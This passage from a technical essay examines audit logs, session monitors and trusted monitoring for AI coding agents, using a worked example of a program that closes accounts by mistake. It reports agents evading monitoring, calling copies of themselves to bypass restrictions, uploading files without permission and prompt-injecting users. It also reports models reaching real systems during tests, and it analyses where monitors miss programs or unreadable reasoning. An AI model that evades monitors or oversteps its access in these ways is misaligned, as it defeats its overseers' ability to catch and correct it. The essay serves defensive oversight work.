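The researchers also added a review process that uses the graph to Codex and tested it on five research tasks. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. In one task, the checks of an outside service had passed, but the record contained a saved response and no live request. This example shows how a reviewer can use logged results to test an agent's claim of success, though five hand-picked cases can't establish a success rate.

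### Protecting the log

An agent that can edit its log can remove evidence, either deliberately or while tidying up files. EPISTEME's harness writes its journal outside the sandbox, one call at a time, so the entries survive if the agent crashes or someone stops it. Code mode in mcp-use lacks this separation, so a program that escaped the library's weak restrictions could probably alter log entries before they left the machine.

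For actions like closing an account, the harness should write a log entry before it makes the call and another when the result arrives. If the machine fails between the two, an investigator can use the first entry to find which account to check. The harness should also not make the call if it can't write to the log, or an attacker could hide actions by first filling the disk.

A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. The harness computes a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous hash:

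hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes the entry for A-0093, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the log could recompute all of these hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system that this person can't change. The chain doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start or actions that nobody logged, but for the closures, the company could look for both by comparing the harness's log with the account service's.

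### The price of keeping results

Results take up most of the space in the log. If each customer record is 2 kilobytes, the 200 lookups add about 400 kilobytes, while the program's text adds less than 1 kilobyte. A company that ran a thousand such jobs a day would collect about 146 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Agents that handle long transcripts, images or video would produce far more.

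Privacy is a more serious problem for the account job. The lookups copy 200 customers' details into the log, including those of the 158 customers whose accounts stayed open. OpenTelemetry advises leaving message content out of the log by default, citing privacy rules, storage costs and the need for separate access rights. For live systems where these concerns apply, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log, so that the people who maintain the software don't automatically get access to customers' data.

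This arrangement also works well with a hash chain. The company can put a hash of each result in the chain and store the result separately. If a customer has a right to have the data deleted, the company can delete the stored copy without breaking the chain.

But an ordinary hash may not protect the customer's privacy. Someone who knew the rest of A-0093's record could guess the login date down to the second, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the log. Ten years contain only about 315 million seconds, so a computer could try them all within minutes. A *keyed hash* prevents this by mixing in a secret that the company stores elsewhere.

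The company could also log only part of each record. The account program reads only the `last_login` field, so 200 account numbers with their login dates would be enough to find all 30 mistakes, and the log would contain no names or addresses. But the company would have to choose which fields to log before it knew what had gone wrong, and a program with a different fault might have depended on a field the company left out.

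## Review of whole sessions and trusted monitors

In the account job, the company had no reason to open its audit log until a customer complained. It could instead have a model read each session soon after it ended and report anything suspicious. AI companies already do this with coding agents that their own staff use.

### How a session monitor differs from a gate

Auto mode's classifier is a *gate*, which allows or blocks one pending action at a time. It has to be quick because the agent is waiting. A *session monitor* reads the whole record of a job, usually afterwards, and can connect a request at the start with an action an hour later. Its false alarms take up some of a reviewer's time but don't interrupt the agent, so a company can let it flag more. But the actions have usually taken effect by the time it flags them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers "asynchronous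 monitoring" separately from "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes, blocking classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes.

Some behaviour is hard to interpret without the whole session. In one case at OpenAI, after hundreds of prompts asking for the time, a model began replying with text that looked like a prompt injection, including an instruction to delete the folder containing a user's SSH keys. A monitor that received only that reply would probably report an attack. OpenAI had the whole session and thought the model was more likely extremely confused, though a model trying to make the prompts stop might have written the same thing.

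### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for *misalignment*, behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers or users intend. The other 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had read and done, including its tool calls and reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

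The monitor found agents that encoded commands to get around monitoring, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or tried to prompt-inject users. According to OpenAI, this happens because its models can be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, especially when the request unintentionally encourages it. The company had found no real cases of sabotage, *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals of the model's own) or *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly).

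The 99.9% figure measures coverage, and OpenAI didn't publish a false-negative rate. The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with other cases. But employees can report only what they notice, so this is a fairly easy test. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system said that testing it against deliberate evasion was a high priority. Until OpenAI has done that, the absence of detected scheming is only modest evidence that no scheming occurred.

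Coverage may also have been lower for other kinds of work. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI, estimated in October that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful qualified for monitoring. The March figure was for coding traffic, so the two numbers don't show that coverage fell.

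A program can do a lot in 30 minutes. The account program could finish in under a minute, and at 0.2 seconds per call a longer program could make 9,000 calls in half an hour. An agent that made the account program's 242 calls directly, at ten seconds each, would need about 40 minutes, so a reviewer alerted half an hour after the first bad closure might still save the last few accounts.

A monitor that receives everything the agent received also gets less information when the agent acts through programs. In the account job, the monitor might flag `or 0`, but it would have no record of the 30 blank dates unless the company added the nested calls and their results to the monitor's input.

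### Searching old sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic has had to search for harm long after it happened. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cybersecurity incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

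Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The first scan missed it because its transcript wasn't among those scanned, so a better monitor would not have caught it. The two-stage design has a similar weakness with programs, because a program can read a web address from a file or database and contact it without printing it. If the transcript contains only the program's text and final output, a filter that looks for addresses may skip the session, and the stronger model would then never review it. Adding network records to the transcripts would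 reduce the problem.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, which would make monitoring more important.

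In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

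They also had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Based on these, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that judgment without the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". It is an expert reading of Anthropic's internal report, and they didn't test the monitoring themselves. Their doubts are credible because Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing. However, the review doesn't estimate how much misbehaviour the monitoring would miss.

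### Reading the model's reasoning

OpenAI's monitor receives the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as whether a monitor can tell from that text that a model is taking dangerous actions. This requires the incriminating reasoning to appear in a form the monitor can read whenever a model succeeds at a misaligned action that requires reasoning. A model that plans a safe answer and then gives a harmful one needs a separate test.

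*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the models' final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning or the whole exchange, and on some tasks the gap widened with more passes. In several examples from one small model, the reasoning explicitly connected a cue in the prompt to the answer. With more passes, the final answer became shorter and left out this connection, although the instructions asked for a brief explanation.

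The "actions" in that study were answers to questions, which contain less evidence than a program. A monitor that sees the account program but no reasoning still sees the rule for closing accounts, including `or 0`. The gap might therefore be smaller for agents that write code.

Developers can also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence during training. If they reward or punish a model for what its reasoning contains, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company expects enough of this pressure to eventually degrade monitorability, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning.

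The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a model to preserve, in its reasoning, distinctions that matter for its output. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models where the researchers had deliberately degraded it, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three safety benchmarks.

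These methods depend on models continuing to reason in readable text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that a monitor could learn less from models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, even if nobody had trained the models to hide anything.

### One stretch of reasoning before hundreds of calls

When the model closes accounts through direct calls, it can reason before each closure. It might write that account A-0093 has no login date and that it will treat the account as inactive. A monitor that received this reasoning could raise an alarm about that particular customer.

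With the account program, the model does all its reasoning before the first lookup. It might write that some dates could be missing and that it will use zero to keep the script from crashing. That would be a useful clue, but it reads like ordinary care with code. The model might also write `or 0` out of habit, without reasoning about it. It next reasons after all 242 calls have run, when it reads the line reporting 42 closures, which looks normal.

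A monitor looking for bad intent wouldn't find any here, because the model made an honest mistake. Programs may make deliberate harm easier for the monitor to detect. A model deliberately closing the wrong accounts through a program would have to work out the whole method in advance, so its reasoning and code would appear together. With direct calls, it could spread the plan over many turns and adjust it along the way. This advantage is smaller if the program's later steps depend on outside data, or if the program calls another model whose reasoning the monitor doesn't receive.

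If the company read the reasoning before the program started, it would have a chance to stop the program. After the session, reading the reasoning can only help with repairs, such as reopening the 30 accounts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues more generally that a monitor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it will prevent harm.

### Trusted monitoring

If a company uses its strongest model to check copies of that model, and the model is working against the company, the monitor may be too. The OpenAI researcher acknowledged this concern but thought using the most powerful models as the main monitors made sense for now, partly because the misalignment OpenAI mostly found was an obsession with completing the task. OpenAI also has several monitors, including older models, check each session.

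*Trusted monitoring* relies on a different model from the start. A trusted monitor is a model judged unlikely to work against its overseers, often because it is too weak to deceive them effectively. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. The stronger model proposes an action.
2. The trusted monitor reads it and gives it a score for how suspicious it looks.
3. The most suspicious actions go to human reviewers, up to the number they have time for.
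4. The harness carries out the other actions, along with any that the reviewers approve.

If reviewers can check 1% of actions, the monitor only has to rank the dangerous ones within the top 1%, and the reviewers then have to recognize them as dangerous. The company can set the cutoff in advance by having the monitor score a sample of ordinary work and finding the score that only 1% of actions exceed.

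The method works well for single tool calls if the weaker model can interpret the unit it scores, the text it scores determines the effect, and the review happens before any harm. A direct call such as `close_account("A-0093")` meets all three conditions fairly well because it is short, it specifies the account, and the harness can hold it for review. The monitor would still need the lookup result to judge whether the closure was justified.

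A program can be too long or complicated for a weaker model to follow. The account program is only about a dozen lines, but a strong coding model can easily write several hundred. If the program is mediated, the monitor can score its nested calls one at a time and pair each closure with the lookup before it. A weak model could probably understand "The record has no login date, and the program is closing the account." For an unmediated program, the monitor would have to work from the script or from a system trace that may contain thousands of events. Sun and colleagues found that monitors have difficulty with long session records.

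A program's text may not determine its effect, and this problem is harder because a more capable monitor doesn't solve it. Suppose the company runs the account program on two lists of customers, one with complete records and one with 30 blank dates. The first run is harmless, and the second closes 30 accounts by mistake. The text is the same in both runs, so a monitor that reads only the text has no basis for scoring them differently. Scoring the nested calls solves this for a mediated program with narrow tools, but not for a script run in a shell.

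The timing of the review depends on where the company can pause the work. The harness can hold a mediated program's nested call while a person reviews it, but Anthropic's limit of about four minutes leaves little time for calls to wait in a queue, so a dry run would work better. For a script with full access to the account service, the only reliable time to review it is before it starts, when the login dates may still be unknown. If the monitor reads a trace or the service's log afterwards, it has better evidence but can no longer prevent the closures. Late review still helps if the company can reverse the action, for example by reopening an account, but not if the script has sent private data to an outsider.

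### What a 1% review budget covers

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 direct calls in a week and its reviewers check 1% of them, which means 100 short reviews. If the agents instead make the same calls through 500 programs of 20 calls each, checking 1% of the programs means 5 long reviews.

The two budgets can take the same amount of time. At one minute per call, reviewing 100 individual calls takes 100 minutes, and so does reviewing 5 programs of 20 calls each. But the monitor can select the individual calls from anywhere in the week's work, whereas selecting a program means including all of its calls, many of which look harmless.

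Suppose 10 of the 10,000 calls are dangerous, each in a different program. A perfect monitor could get all ten read if the reviewer can read 100 calls, but if the reviewer can read only five whole programs, at least five dangerous programs would go unread. False alarms would use up some of these reviews. If a monitor flagged 0.4% of harmless calls, the rate at which auto mode blocks them, they would fill about 40 of the 100 call reviews and still leave room for all ten dangerous calls. If it flagged harmless programs at the same rate, they would fill about two of the five program reviews, leaving three for the ten dangerous programs.

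The difference is also large if the company picks its audits at random. If each call has an independent 1% chance of review, the chance that a reviewer gets at least one of the account program's 30 bad closures is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

If the company samples whole programs, the reviewer has only a 1% chance of getting the program. The reviewer must also recognize the mistake, and for that they need the lookup result in the first case and must read the code carefully in the second.

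A few long reviews also provide poor evidence about the programs that weren't reviewed. If 100 randomly chosen calls are all harmless, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of its calls are dangerous. If five randomly chosen programs are all harmless, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of its programs are dangerous.

Long reviews do have advantages. A reviewer who reads the whole program can notice a harmful sequence in which every call looks normal, and can find the faulty rule behind all 30 closures. A reviewer who checks 100 similar calls one at a time may stop paying attention, as many testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts seem to have done.

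For mediated programs, a company can get much of the benefit of both by grouping similar calls before the review. Ordinary software could sort the account program's 242 calls into four groups: 170 lookups that returned a date, 30 that returned a blank, 12 closures that followed a date and 30 that followed a blank. The reviewer would read the program, the size of each group and one example from each. That is much less work than reading every call, and it puts the blank dates next to the closures they caused. The software could form these groups by checking which fields were empty, so it wouldn't need a rule about inactive accounts.

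If the program's account closures waited for approval as a batch, the reviewer could do this before any account closed. For the script run in a shell, the harness can't group the calls until the company recovers them from decrypted traffic, and the accounts would probably be closed by then.
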